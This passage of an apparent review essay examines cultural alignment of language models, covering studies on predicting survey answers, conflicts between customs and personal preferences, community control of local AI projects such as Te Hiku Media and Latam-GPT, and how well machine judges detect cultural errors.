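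When language models played members of these communities, their answers were closer to those of people aged 18 to 44 than to those of older people. In Singapore, they were closer to the answers of Chinese, Indian and Malay participants than to those of smaller groups such as Eurasians. Yao and colleagues also asked participants for their own values and for the values they thought their community held. In nearly every community, the models came closer to the values participants attributed to their community than to the values they held themselves.

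A system with a memory could avoid some of this by learning about the user directly. But what people say about their values in general is a weak guide to their decisions. For each situation, participants ranked the values that mattered to their answer. Yao and colleagues then checked whether each person's own questionnaire put pairs of values, such as conformity and self-direction, in the same order. It did about 53 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Part of the weakness may come from the method, because a language model translated the participants' wording into the questionnaire's ten values, and any mistakes would push the result towards chance.

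The ranking also changed with the subject. On average, participants put conformity ahead of self-direction in questions about law and rights, but self-direction well ahead in questions about their own life choices. A chatbot that remembers a user as "independent-minded" from a conversation about careers could easily misjudge what that person wants when a parent falls ill.

Adding more facts to the profile does not necessarily help either. *ACE-Align* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict survey answers in 14 countries for people described by gender, education, marital status and whether they lived in a city. A score of 100 would mean that the prediction matched the survey's spread of answers exactly. The untrained model, a small version of Llama, scored 81.3 when given one of these facts and 80.6 when given all four. The nine other methods in the comparison also did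 slightly worse with four. Narrower groups contain fewer respondents, which makes the survey figures less certain and may explain some of the drop.

Luo and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can misjudge the effect of one fact about a person. Suppose city dwellers choose an answer 10 percentage points more often than villagers who are otherwise alike. Predicting a difference of 25 points is stereotyping, because it exaggerates a real tendency. Predicting 2 points is erasure, because it treats the groups as nearly the same. Predicting that villagers choose the answer more often flips the sign of the effect.

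ACE-Align trains a model to get these differences right. For each possible answer y, the effect of living in a city is

effect(y) = P(y | city, rest of profile) − P(y | village, rest of profile)

The method adds up the model's effects from one end of the answer scale to the other and compares the running totals with those from the survey. For example, on a question with three options, survey effects of +0.20, 0 and −0.20 give running totals of 0.20, 0.20 and 0, while model effects of +0.05, 0 and −0.05 give 0.05, 0.05 and 0. The average gap is (0.15 + 0.15 + 0) / 3 = 0.10, and training reduces it. The model's answers for two groups could differ by the right amount and both be wrong, so training also rewards the answer that people with each profile chose most often.

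This raised the score for four-fact profiles from 80.6 to 85.4 and narrowed the gap between richer and poorer countries. It did less well in Ethiopia, where it scored 78.5, compared with 84.0 for a standard reinforcement learning method.

All of this improves predictions about groups. If 60 per cent of married women in Indian villages would give a certain answer, a perfectly trained model can predict that percentage but not whether the woman using it would give that answer. Luo and colleagues themselves warn against treating such associations as descriptions of individuals.

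### When a preference conflicts with a custom

Personalisation matters most to users who want something other than what the people around them expect. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces PACT, a test of such conflicts. In one item, a guest at a meal in India wants to start eating while the food is hot, but the custom is to wait for the host. The model has to choose between following the custom and allowing the preference.

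Borah and colleagues took the customs from two existing collections, one of etiquette stories from 75 countries and one based on Wikipedia that covers 149. They used GPT-4o to write a plausible preference for going against each custom. They varied the country, age and gender of the guest and host, and whether the guest, the host or both favoured breaking the custom. This produced 318,720 items, on which they tested GPT-5.4-mini and five open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

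| Share of choices that allowed the preference | Wikipedia-based items | Etiquette stories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 34.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek | 23.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| OLMo | 3.2% | 20.7% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 0.6% |

All six models usually followed the custom, but some did so more often than others. DeepSeek and OLMo swapped places between the two collections, so it would be a mistake to treat these rates as fixed traits. The identical figures for GPT-5.4-mini may be an error, since the paper elsewhere gives about 36 per cent. Instructing the models to balance customs and preferences changed the rate by about one point for five of them and by nearly eight for DeepSeek.

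A person's reason for departing from a custom made little difference to the models' recommendations. The models allowed 23.5 per cent of preferences that concerned serious matters such as health, safety or privacy, and 24.4 per cent of those that concerned minor convenience. A human adviser would probably treat a guest with an allergy differently from one in a hurry. Agreement between the two people mattered more. In runs with larger open-weight models, the preference prevailed in 1.9 per cent of cases when only the guest wanted it and in 26.2 per cent when both did, so the models usually recommended the custom even when neither person wanted to follow it.

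Borah and colleagues report that the models' choices shifted by 7.8 per cent with the country, 1 per cent with age and 0.7 per cent with gender. The models more often allowed personal preferences in Western and Latin American settings, and more often required custom in most of Asia and the Middle East. Llama allowed preferences most often for Australia and required custom most often for Bangladesh. The researchers caution that these differences may reflect stereotypes in the training data, and the collections also contain different kinds of customs for different countries. Although the average effect of age was small, it made a stark difference in some cases. In one Iranian example, a model let a young man offer things with his left hand, as he preferred, but told an older man to follow custom and use his right.

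Borah and colleagues then put 63 of the situations to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants gave their own choice and the one they thought most people would consider appropriate. The researchers measured agreement as the share who picked the more common answer, so a 70–30 split counts as 70 per cent.

| Country in the situation | Agreement | Would follow the custom themselves |
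|---|---|---|
| The participant's own | 80–81% | 66.0% |
| A nearby country | 89–91% | 74.5% |
| A distant country | 88–89% | 79.3% |

People agreed least about their own country and were also least inclined to follow its customs. The levels of agreement are probably too high. Percentages such as 66.7 and 83.3 in the paper's examples suggest that only about six people judged some items, and chance produces large majorities in groups that small. The difference between home and abroad is still plausible. A Brazilian knows when it is fine to turn down coffee in Brazil, but may follow a Nepalese custom strictly for fear of giving offence.

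People's own choices can also differ from what they believe others expect. Brazilians chose the preference over the custom for themselves 42 per cent of the time, but thought others would consider that choice appropriate only 30 per cent of the time. In the United States and South Africa, people chose the preference less often than they thought others would consider it appropriate.

The models often picked the same answer as the human majority, but how much their answers varied was a poor guide to which situations divided people. Borah and colleagues had each model answer as people of various countries, ages and genders, then compared how consistent its answers were on each item with how much the human participants agreed. The highest correlation was 0.24, from GPT-5.4-mini, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect match. Giving the models the participants' backgrounds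 brought OLMo and Qwen closer to human rates of following customs but moved DeepSeek further away.

PACT's forced choice between two options is a weakness, particularly with small models. In a check on the survey questions, OLMo chose the option that followed the custom 42 per cent of the time when that option came first and 88 per cent when it came second. Random ordering evens this out in the averages, but a model whose answer can change with the order of the options is hardly basing it on the user's situation.

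### Dissenters and the people they live with

These results support an objection to cultural alignment as a goal. A model that learns to answer as most people in a country would may press the majority's norms on people who disagree. The newly married woman in Jeripity Venkata's audit could be such a person. In many places, a model that matched her country's survey answers more closely would be more likely to side with the families who want her to give up her career. She may already know what the majority thinks, and may have asked a chatbot instead of a relative for that reason.

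Members of minorities can face the same pressure even if they don't want to rebel. Indonesia has hundreds of ethnic groups, and among the Minangkabau of Sumatra a mother's brother traditionally has authority over her children. Advice to settle a family quarrel by consulting the father's eldest brother might seem natural to another Indonesian family but could insult a Minangkabau one.

A culturally aligned model could also help a norm persist after most people have privately given it up. Yao and colleagues note that people's sense of what their community expects can lag behind their own changing priorities, and the simulated personas in their experiments were closer to the supposed expectations. If a chatbot told millions of users that everyone around them still held the old view, those who no longer held it would have less reason to say so.

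Pure personalisation faces the opposite objection, that it ignores the people the user must live among. Yao and colleagues argue that individual preferences cannot settle what is appropriate in a social situation, since that also depends on relationships and shared expectations. The friend's relatives will react to whatever he does, and the chatbot has heard only his account of them. If he writes that he has had enough, a system that simply adapts to him will help him leave. His mother may then have to explain his absence from the next family gathering, and his relatives might not call him when his father falls ill.

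The friend's story could support either objection, depending on facts the article did not report. If he wanted to stay close to his family and needed a way to be heard, asking an elder to mediate was probably good advice. But if a relative had been taking his money for years with the elders' approval, the advice to set boundaries would have been better, and a model adapted to Indonesian averages would have sent him back to the people who were wronging him.

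A good adviser would use the custom to judge how the relatives are likely to react, but would leave the decision to him. The adviser might explain that a direct refusal could shame his uncle, suggest a cousin who could carry the message, and describe what he would probably lose by breaking off contact. PACT does not allow such an answer. Borah and colleagues acknowledge that real decisions often involve compromise or negotiation, which their two options exclude.

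### Whether this amounts to individual attention

Giving that kind of advice takes cultural knowledge, which developers must still supply when they personalise a chatbot. The friend might never mention that his uncle is the eldest, because he takes the importance of seniority for granted. A chatbot would need to have learned that seniority matters in order to ask about it. One that had learned only about American families might ask many careful questions about his feelings without asking about his uncle.

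Individual attention also involves judging which details matter. Chatbots can easily collect details from any number of users, and large models can act on a detail with one plain consequence, such as a preferred unit of measurement, when their instructions explain how. This is real attention to the individual, even if no person provides it. In harder cases, current evidence suggests that the attention is more superficial. The models in PACT gave a medical need hardly more weight than a convenience, and they could barely distinguish a contested custom from a settled one.

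That evidence comes mostly from small models that had to choose between fixed options and could not ask questions. A fairer test would let a strong current model question people about real disputes for as long as they were willing to answer. Some weeks later, researchers could ask those people, and their relatives where possible, whether the advice had suited the family. They could then compare the model's results with those of a counsellor who knew the culture. Without such a test, the claim that a chatbot can do a counsellor's work in a family quarrel is a guess about what better models could do with the user's answers.

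## Leaving the work to communities and local institutions

In most research on cultural alignment, the developer decides how a model should use cultural knowledge, even when local people supply the data. For example, Indonesians might teach a chatbot that seniority matters in a family, but the developer decides how that should affect its advice to a younger brother. Supporters of community control want communities to do both. They would serve thousands of cultures by having many institutions do the work, each for people it knows, instead of enlarging one system until it covers everyone. Cultural knowledge could then stay local, because the approach grows by adding institutions.

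### A shared model and local authority

Under this arrangement, a company or public laboratory trains a general base model and lets others adapt it. A local institution collects data and writes tests for its own language or region. A community body can then authorise or refuse a use of the result, or order a correction.

Many projects have the first two parts without the third. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) describes how developers adapted one speech recogniser to Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin. Native speakers helped them distinguish proper accents from corrupted characters in the Kikuyu transcripts. A Kalenjin reviewer confirmed that marks such as "(pause)" were annotators' notes, not speech. The developers acknowledge that this review does not replace community governance, since correcting transcripts gives people much less power than deciding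 what happens to the recordings.

*Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) distinguishes such projects on a five-level scale, based on who started the project, who designs it, who runs it from day to day and who controls the data. At level 1, outsiders consult the community and do everything else themselves. At level 3, community members run a project that outsiders designed. At level 5, the community does all four. People may call a project at any of these levels "community-based", so the label gives little information about who can refuse.

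A body with real authority would need concrete materials to work with. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) lists what community language work can supply to auditors, including test phrases, labels for errors, conditions for refusal and records of how people settled disagreements. For a chatbot that gives family advice, an Indonesian body might write fifty quarrels as test cases, define an error called "ignores the older relatives", and rule that the chatbot must not advise on inheritance.

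### The argument from care

Taiwan's cyber ambassador, previously its digital minister, makes the political case in AI Frontiers for letting the people who live with AI's results help steer it. The ambassador argues that a few companies now choose the training data, set the goals and define what counts as aligned, while the people most affected have almost no say. The ambassador compares this to social media in the 2010s, when platforms wrote global rules and could not apply them sensibly to billions of posts in very different societies, and concludes that no small group can make all these judgements well.

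The ambassador's main example is a wave of AI-generated investment scams on Facebook in 2024. The government texted 200,000 random people to ask what to do. A group of 447 people, chosen to mirror the population by age, education, region and occupation, discussed the problem at tables of ten. Parliament unanimously supported new laws within months, and the ambassador says the scam advertisements were gone by 2025.

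From this and other experience the ambassador and a colleague at Oxford derived six practices based on the ethics of care, a school of moral philosophy that starts from people's needs and relationships. The first is attentiveness, which here means giving people real and continuing power to steer a technology. In practice it would require three changes:

- Developers publish the rules their models follow, and a model cites the rule behind an answer, so that outsiders can check it.
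- Laws let users take their data to another service, so companies have a reason to treat them well.
- Communities get their own assistants, adapted to their history, dialect and norms.

The ambassador would train these assistants with community feedback, which, unlike ordinary preference training, rewards answers that people with opposing views all find reasonable. In the earlier example, 70 raters preferred "set boundaries" and 30 preferred "ask an elder to mediate". Suppose all 100 now say which replies they could accept, and a third reply suggests sending a cousin with a message.

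| Reply | Accepted by the 70 | Accepted by the 30 | Accepted by all 100 | Lower of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set boundaries | 90% | 20% | 69% | 20% |
| Ask an elder | 30% | 90% | 48% | 30% |
| Send a cousin | 60% | 70% | 63% | 60% |

A system that follows the majority still chooses "set boundaries", while one that scores each reply by how well it satisfies the less satisfied group chooses the reply about the cousin. The majority can then no longer simply outvote the minority. But this method could also reward bland answers that nobody objects to, like the AI-written story morals that readers in 14 countries preferred to those written by people.

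The scam example is weak support for using this approach on culture. It is a participant's own account, and nearly everyone in Taiwan opposes fraud. The citizens also took months to settle one question, whereas a chatbot gets a different question every second. A citizens' panel could write general rules for family advice, which is design-time oversight, but a person or a system would still have to apply them to each quarrel.

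### Four layers of a local system

Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan, has its own varieties and has been losing speakers to Mandarin. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (Chang, 2026) uses Hakka to examine what a culturally grounded system would need. It distinguishes four layers, any of which can fail while the others work.

| Layer | What it requires | How it can fail |
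|---|---|---|
| Resources | Material from different dialects, places and generations, with a record of its origin | A large collection consists mostly of official writing in one dialect |
| Model | Answers that keep the dialect a user asked for and don't turn one village's practice into a general rule | The model finds correct facts but frames them inappropriately |
| Services | Tools that people can use for everyday tasks, including by voice | The people who would use a good model can't get access to it |
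| Governance | Power to authorise collection, define errors, order corrections and limit reuse | The developer holds meetings but need not act on them |

This distinction explains why more Hakka text would not be enough. Chang cites 2025 experiments in which connecting a model to web search improved its scores on cultural facts, but judges did not find it more familiar with the culture, and its answers sometimes became more stereotyped.

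Chang then states eight propositions, all of which he says still need testing. In one, he predicts that people who could use Hakka will switch to Mandarin when an AI tool works better in Mandarin. Surveys from 2004, 2011 and 2016 link the loss of Hakka to television, migration and marriage outside the group, so AI could plausibly add to that loss, but nobody has measured whether it does.

The sixth proposition matters most for community control. It predicts that if two systems have equally good data and models, the one whose community has meaningful authority over evaluation and correction will be better at finding and fixing serious cultural errors. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups the same Hakka model, letting only one group order changes, and counting the errors that remained a year later. Chang suggests checking whether corrections change what the system does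 afterwards, which is more informative than counting consultation meetings.

### Te Hiku Media

The best-known working example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori media organisation in the far north of New Zealand. It wanted software to transcribe te reo Māori, the Māori language, and needed recordings from learners and children as well as fluent speakers. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of labelled speech. NVIDIA supplies some of Te Hiku's software and so has an interest in the story, but *Power to the People?* (2022) also reports that Te Hiku collected 300 hours in ten days in 2018.

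The system is 92 per cent accurate for Māori and 82 per cent accurate for speech that mixes Māori and English, according to an article carried by Telkom University (2026). Te Hiku also offers an app for practising pronunciation, which ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, describes as an attempt to restore the native sound of the language. Both tools are useful, and a local organisation built them with its own community. However, they recognise and teach speech, and transcription accuracy doesn't show whether a Māori chatbot would give good advice, for example about a funeral.

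The clearer achievement is in governance. Te Hiku uses a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Contributors keep ownership of their recordings, and the licence forbids uses such as discrimination and surveillance, the New Zealand news site The Spinoff reports. Companies tried to obtain the data, and the community drew up protocols that require any technology built on it to benefit Māori people directly. The community can therefore refuse uses it objects to, at least for the recordings Te Hiku holds.

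### Latam-GPT

Latam-GPT is a much larger and less local project. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) launched it on 10 February 2026, after training the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on a further 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in Spanish, Portuguese and English. CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, complains that a general model asked for an example to use in a Latin American school will probably produce one about George Washington.

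LatamGPT received only US$550,000 in direct funding, and Amazon cloud credits covered the first training, according to Diario Financiero's *Esta semana debuta LatamGPT, el primer modelo de lenguaje creado en Chile*. That figure excludes much of the real cost. The same newspaper reports that a Chilean university spent about US$5 million on a computing cluster for later versions, while Rivero (2026), in *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities*, puts the computing centre at US$10 million. La Tercera's *LatamGPT* reports that more than 100 professionals from 60 institutions were involved, while Rivero reports more than 200 collaborators and 33 institutional alliances.

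Few members of the public will have used Latam-GPT, because CENIA released it as a base model for developers rather than a chatbot. Soto concedes that other models will probably do better on very sophisticated questions. CENIA's manager, Rodrigo Durán, told La Tercera that Latam-GPT is more accurate about Latin American culture, public policy and literature.

That claim still lacks independent support. In *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions about 20 Latin American countries from Wikipedia articles, but their results table has an empty row for Latam-GPT. The table does include PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, which answered 82.0 per cent of the Spanish questions correctly, compared with 81.5 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini, a general model from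 OpenAI, and 85.4 per cent for Mistral's largest model. The comparison is unlikely to be biased against regional models, because two of the researchers are affiliated with CENIA and PatagonIA's developers supplied their own result.

### Cultural sensitivity in local and frontier models

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains the broadest comparison of local models with frontier models, the strongest general models from large developers. Its cultural part has 100 scenarios for each of ten countries. Each scenario hides a breach of custom inside an ordinary request. In Türkiye, for example, throwing bread away is disrespectful, and a user might mention planning to do so while asking for help with something else. The score is the share of relevant answers in which the model noticed the problem.

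Ten frontier models detected it 49.9 per cent of the time on average. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 76.1 per cent. Three local models from each country except the United States did far worse.

| Country | Average of ten frontier models | Best frontier model | Best local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 59.8% | 89.0% | 30.0% |
| Indonesia | 52.9% | 82.0% | 4.0% |
| Germany | 51.6% | 72.0% | 2.0% |
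| Japan | 51.5% | 81.0% | 13.1% |
| Spain | 47.2% | 73.0% | 2.0% |
| France | 46.1% | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| United Arab Emirates | 44.1% | 81.0% | 14.4% |
| Türkiye | 38.5% | 64.0% | 1.8% |
| India | 37.7% | 63.0% | 7.0% |

Of the 27 local models, 25 scored below 15 per cent and eight scored zero. The Indonesian companies GoTo and Indosat built Sahabat-AI with AI Singapore. Its two versions detected 3 and 4 per cent of the Indonesian problems, so a model made in Indonesia would apparently have been a poor choice for the friend with the family dispute.

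The test may exaggerate the gap. Choi and colleagues ran the Indonesian models in compressed form on ordinary processors, which can lower the quality of answers. Many local models are also small, and those with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged 1.1 per cent, compared with 13.8 per cent for those above 50 billion. Neither size nor local origin fully explains the low scores, however. A Korean model with 519 billion parameters scored only 7 per cent, and two of the ten frontier models, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, scored 11.5 and 13.8 per cent.

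The choice of customs probably helped the frontier models too. An OpenAI research tool searched the web for sensitive customs, and Claude Opus 4.6, which came second in the test, wrote the scenarios. Two native speakers per country then chose among the candidates, so a custom that only villagers know had little chance of being included.

A model can also miss a hidden problem despite having the relevant knowledge. When Choi and colleagues asked the frontier models about the same customs in short, direct questions, recognition rose from 49.9 to 83.2 per cent. They did not report this comparison for local models, so Sahabat-AI may have had more knowledge of Indonesia than its answers showed.

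Another test suggests that a model can be fluent in local languages without knowing local facts. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 questions about Nigerian population and health statistics, in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria. N-ATLaS, a model with 8 billion parameters adapted to Nigerian languages, answered 15 per cent correctly in English and between 6 and 12 per cent in the others. GPT-5.6 answered 28 per cent correctly in English and between 22 and 31 per cent in the others. N-ATLaS did worst in Igbo, although its developers had given it as many Igbo training examples as Hausa ones and their raters had judged its Igbo better than its Yorùbá.

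A model can do badly on statistics such as birth rates and still do well on customs. When Afolabi and colleagues extended their questions to all 54 African countries, their best frontier model scored 26 per cent on statistics and 96 per cent on culture. This suggests that Nigerian culture is much better covered online than Nigerian statistics, though factual questions about culture are easier to answer than requests for advice.

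None of these tests compares a local model with the general model it was built from. Sahabat-AI might be better than the small Llama and Gemma models beneath it and still do much worse than Gemini. In the PLURAL experiments, training on local survey answers did improve models over their starting points. The tests are also weak evidence about community control, because a company can build a national model without giving any community the right to refuse. For somebody choosing a chatbot today, though, the comparison with Gemini is what matters.

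### Money and staff

Communications of the ACM's *Aligning AI with Culture* notes that many communities lack the money and technical resources to build language models. The Hula of Papua New Guinea, whose language has about 10,000 speakers, built a translation dataset without much of either. Members of a WhatsApp group were discussing whether AI could speed up Bible translation, and one of them, who was technical but not a web developer, used AI coding assistants to build a platform for collecting sentences. Olewale and colleagues report that 77 translators and 4 reviewers produced 12,124 pairs of English and Hula sentences. The technology cost less than US$20. Better-off members in the cities contribute to a fund that rewards villagers with 0.10 kina a sentence, or about 1,200 kina for the whole collection.

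This is level 5 on the scale, but no model exists yet. The typical sentence has eight words, so the collection has perhaps 100,000 words, while Latam-GPT's extra training used 300 billion tokens. The Hula plan to start with translation, then move to speech recognition. A chatbot that could discuss a Hula inheritance is a long way off, and it would have to get most of its general ability from a model built by others.

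Communities can spread some of the cost by sharing work. Masakhane, a network for African languages, has more than 1,000 participants in 30 countries, and its members can build on open models instead of starting from nothing. Computing power is harder to share when communities have none of their own. Latam-GPT began on Amazon's cloud and now runs on Microsoft's, and TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) reports that Microsoft has promised US$250,000 in credits until February 2027. An institution that depends on a supplier in this way may find it hard to refuse that supplier anything important. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* reports that Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, wants small computing centres owned by Indigenous communities. These centres would need steady funding of their own.

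### Who speaks for a community

Giving authority to a community means giving it to particular people. Chang warns that the arrangement may favour recognised experts, the dominant dialect or whoever has better access to technology. On the Hula platform, the reviewers are the administrators of the WhatsApp group. They are a sensible choice for checking translations, but they might be the wrong people to decide what a chatbot tells a young woman whose family wants her to give up her career.

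Taiwan chooses people by lot. This stops local notables from appointing themselves, but it gives small groups very few seats. A minority that makes up 3 per cent of the population would have had about 13 of the 447 places, so at least 30 of the 45 or so tables would have had none of its members. Reserved seats would help, as would a rule like the one in the table above, which prevents a large group from outvoting a small one. Chang would also record disagreements about what is authentic instead of treating them as mistakes to remove. The young woman can also protect herself by asking a different chatbot, as long as her community's assistant is not the only one available to her.

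A model built for one community can also underrepresent smaller communities within it. Latam-GPT is meant to represent Latin America better than models from the English-speaking world do, but a Mapuche or Quechua speaker could object that it doesn't represent them either. Durán calls Indigenous languages an ethical and technical priority in El Español's *Latam GPT se hace realidad* (2026), but CENIA has left them to later versions.

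Māori projects have dealt with this by asking who the material belongs to. Telkom University's article describes a separate model that produces Māori speech. Keegan, the university researcher responsible for it, has not released it publicly. He is discussing its future with three tribes, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, because he thinks they should be its guardians. Neither the university nor Māori in general would decide what happens to it.

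This works for recordings because each one was made by someone who belongs to a particular community. Advice is harder to assign to one community. If a Minangkabau woman in Jakarta with a Javanese husband asks a chatbot about an inheritance, a Minangkabau body, a Javanese one and a national one could each claim the authority to answer. The chatbot would have to ask her which customs the family follows, and the bodies would need to have agreed beforehand that her answer determines whose guidance applies.

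### Community authority over stronger models

Since local models trail so far behind, a community might do better to seek authority over a frontier model than to build its own. It could then apply its tests, corrections and refusals to a system that already detects most hidden breaches of custom. The phrase "local AI" tends to combine where a model comes from with who can change it, and this arrangement would also separate the two.

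Large companies have conceded some control over data. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) describes a project in which Indigenous staff collect the recordings, an Indigenous committee advises on governance and Google does not own the speech data. In 2024 Microsoft agreed with the office of the Māori trustee to store Māori data in New Zealand under Māori rules. A right to change what Gemini or ChatGPT tells people about their families would be a larger concession, and the company could withdraw it unless a contract or a law prevented that. The published rules proposed in AI Frontiers would at least give a community something specific to dispute.

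Some communities will prefer to keep their data out of such systems, a choice that *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) defends as legitimate. Refusal protects their recordings, but a frontier model will still answer questions about these communities, using whatever outsiders have published.

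## Whether machine judges can replace people from the culture

A community that keeps its recordings to itself, or wins some authority over a frontier model, still has to check the model's answers. Someone who knows the culture must read them, and most communities have few such people with the time. Developers and researchers therefore often use machine judges, which can process more answers in a day than a person could read in a year.

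If machine judges can detect cultural faults as insiders do, checking becomes cheap for every community, including those that could never pay a review panel. Otherwise, culturally grounded alignment can scale only as far as insiders can check it, however many people a chatbot can serve.

A machine judge may miss the same things as the model it grades, because both have learnt from much the same text. But checking can be easier than writing, just as the frontier models that Choi and colleagues tested recognised more customs in direct questions than in ordinary requests. A judge told to look for faults might catch some that the same model would have made when writing.

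### Finding errors in long answers

The most detailed evidence comes from *JuICE* (2026), a test by researchers at the Korean university KAIST, Google and Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia. They built it in four steps:

1. Three language models wrote stories, creative ideas and practical advice for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. They wrote in English and in each country's main language, which made seven combinations of 150 answers, or 1,050 in all. Another model then corrected the grammar so that language mistakes would not crowd out cultural ones.
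2. Two native speakers read each answer separately, highlighted anything that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong, and explained why. The 44 people who did this had each spent at least half their life in the country concerned.
3. Two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, marked the same answers in the same way.
4. The native speakers checked each other's marks and all of the machines' marks. An error stayed in the dataset only if every person who checked it agreed.

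This left 7,470 confirmed errors. The researchers then had ten mostly newer models search the same answers for errors and compared their marks with the confirmed ones. A mark counted as correct if the words it shared with a confirmed error made up at least about a fifth of all the words covered by either.

Three numbers describe the result. Precision is the share of the judge's marks that match a confirmed error, and recall is the share of confirmed errors that the judge finds. A judge that marks every sentence has excellent recall and poor precision, while one that marks only the most blatant mistake has the reverse. The F1 score from the CultureManager experiments, here on a scale up to 1, is high only if both are:

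F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

In a set of answers with 100 confirmed errors, the best judge would find about 55 and make about 64 marks that match no confirmed error. Some of those 64 may still be real errors, because the dataset leaves out anything the native speakers disagreed on.

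A developer could easily make these judges look better by reporting accuracy instead. When asked whether single sentences contained an error, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 85 per cent of the time but found only 24 per cent of the faulty sentences. Most sentences contain no error, so a judge that rarely flags errors will still be right most of the time.

Native speakers also miss many errors, which makes an F1 of 0.51 less poor than it sounds. The finished dataset has about seven errors per answer, but native speakers marked an average of only 2.26 in the first round. The machines found many of the others, and people agreed with them once they saw the marks. A native speaker reading alone therefore noticed at most about a third of the confirmed errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half, though it had an advantage because an earlier Gemini model had helped compile the list.

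People and machines evidently notice different errors. No machine judge caught more than 48 per cent of the errors that the native speakers had found for themselves. Adding a machine judge to a panel of native speakers would therefore catch more errors, but replacing the panel with the judge would miss over half of the errors the speakers had found.

### The errors that judges miss

Machine judges disproportionately miss thick errors. The researchers sorted all the errors using categories adapted from the South Asian picture workshops. Thick errors made up 46.5 per cent of the errors found by people, 39.1 per cent of those found by Gemini 3 Pro and 24.0 per cent of those found by GPT-5.1.

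One story in *JuICE* calls the scent of jasmine a sign of peace. Many Indonesians, especially Javanese, associate a sudden smell of jasmine with funerals and the presence of spirits, so the line makes a gentle scene eerie. In a story about Bangladesh, a character sits in a coffee shop instead of the roadside tea stall that any local reader would expect. Neither story states a false fact. By contrast, one answer mentioned a bachelor's degree in environmental science at Universitas Gadjah Mada, and anybody could check the university's list of courses and find that it offers no such degree.

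Among the six best judges, recall fell as errors became harder to look up:

| Type of error | Recall |
|---|---|
| Plain language mistakes | 0.36–0.72 |
| Incorrect cultural facts | 0.38–0.69 |
| Connotation | 0.25–0.55 |
| Wrong group or region | 0.28–0.47 |
| Missing cultural context | 0.19–0.31 |

Missing context is probably the hardest problem for a judge to catch because the text contains nothing to flag. One answer listed Indonesia's minority religions but left out Catholicism and Confucianism, which the government recognises separately. A judge can detect this omission only if it already has the full list.

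These categories are somewhat uncertain, because a Gemini model assigned most of them and its agreement with people was moderate, at 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But two people agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.59, so people also have trouble telling thick from thin.

Automated methods that check facts or norms one at a time did worse than the judges. Breaking answers into separate claims and checking each against Wikipedia gave an F1 of 0.20, and using Google Search instead gave 0.12. Another method checks whether an answer agrees with a custom recorded in a database. It approved a sentence about modern Korean bakeries using black garlic in chocolate truffles and ice cream, because the database included an entry that Koreans often eat sweet garlic bread. The Korean annotators objected that no such desserts exist.

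Instructions with a definition and example paragraphs for each error type raised Gemma 4's recall from 0.34 to 0.39 but lowered its precision from 0.60 to 0.52, so its F1 improved by only 0.01. Recall rose by 6.8 points for thick errors and 4.5 for thin ones. The choice of examples also mattered, since recall fell in four of the five thick categories when the examples showed only thin errors.

A small gain in F1 may understate the practical benefit. If people review whatever the judge marks, they can discard a false alarm in seconds but will never see an error the judge missed, so losing some precision to gain recall is worthwhile. The judge would still miss most thick errors.

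### Different results in different communities

Averages over several countries can hide a community for which a machine judge hardly works. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared five communities: the Hausa of northern Nigeria, the Kikuyu and Luo of Kenya, the AmaXhosa of South Africa and the Xichangana of Mozambique. Seven models wrote 199 short illustrated stories about living with diabetes, in Portuguese for the Xichangana and in English for the others. After a week of practice, nineteen people from the communities scored the stories on cultural fit from 0 to 100, and five machine judges scored them with the same written guide.

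The table gives the correlations between the judges' scores and each community's average scores.

| Community | Lowest judge | Highest judge | Agreement among the human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Hausa | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kikuyu | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Xichangana | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| AmaXhosa | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.60–0.63 |

Every judge's scores correlated strongly with the Luo community's. For the AmaXhosa, four of the five judges had correlations between 0.26 and 0.33, and none was clearly better than chance once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. With about 40 stories per community, the true value behind a measured correlation of 0.30 could be anywhere from about zero to 0.56, but even 0.56 is well below the Luo results.

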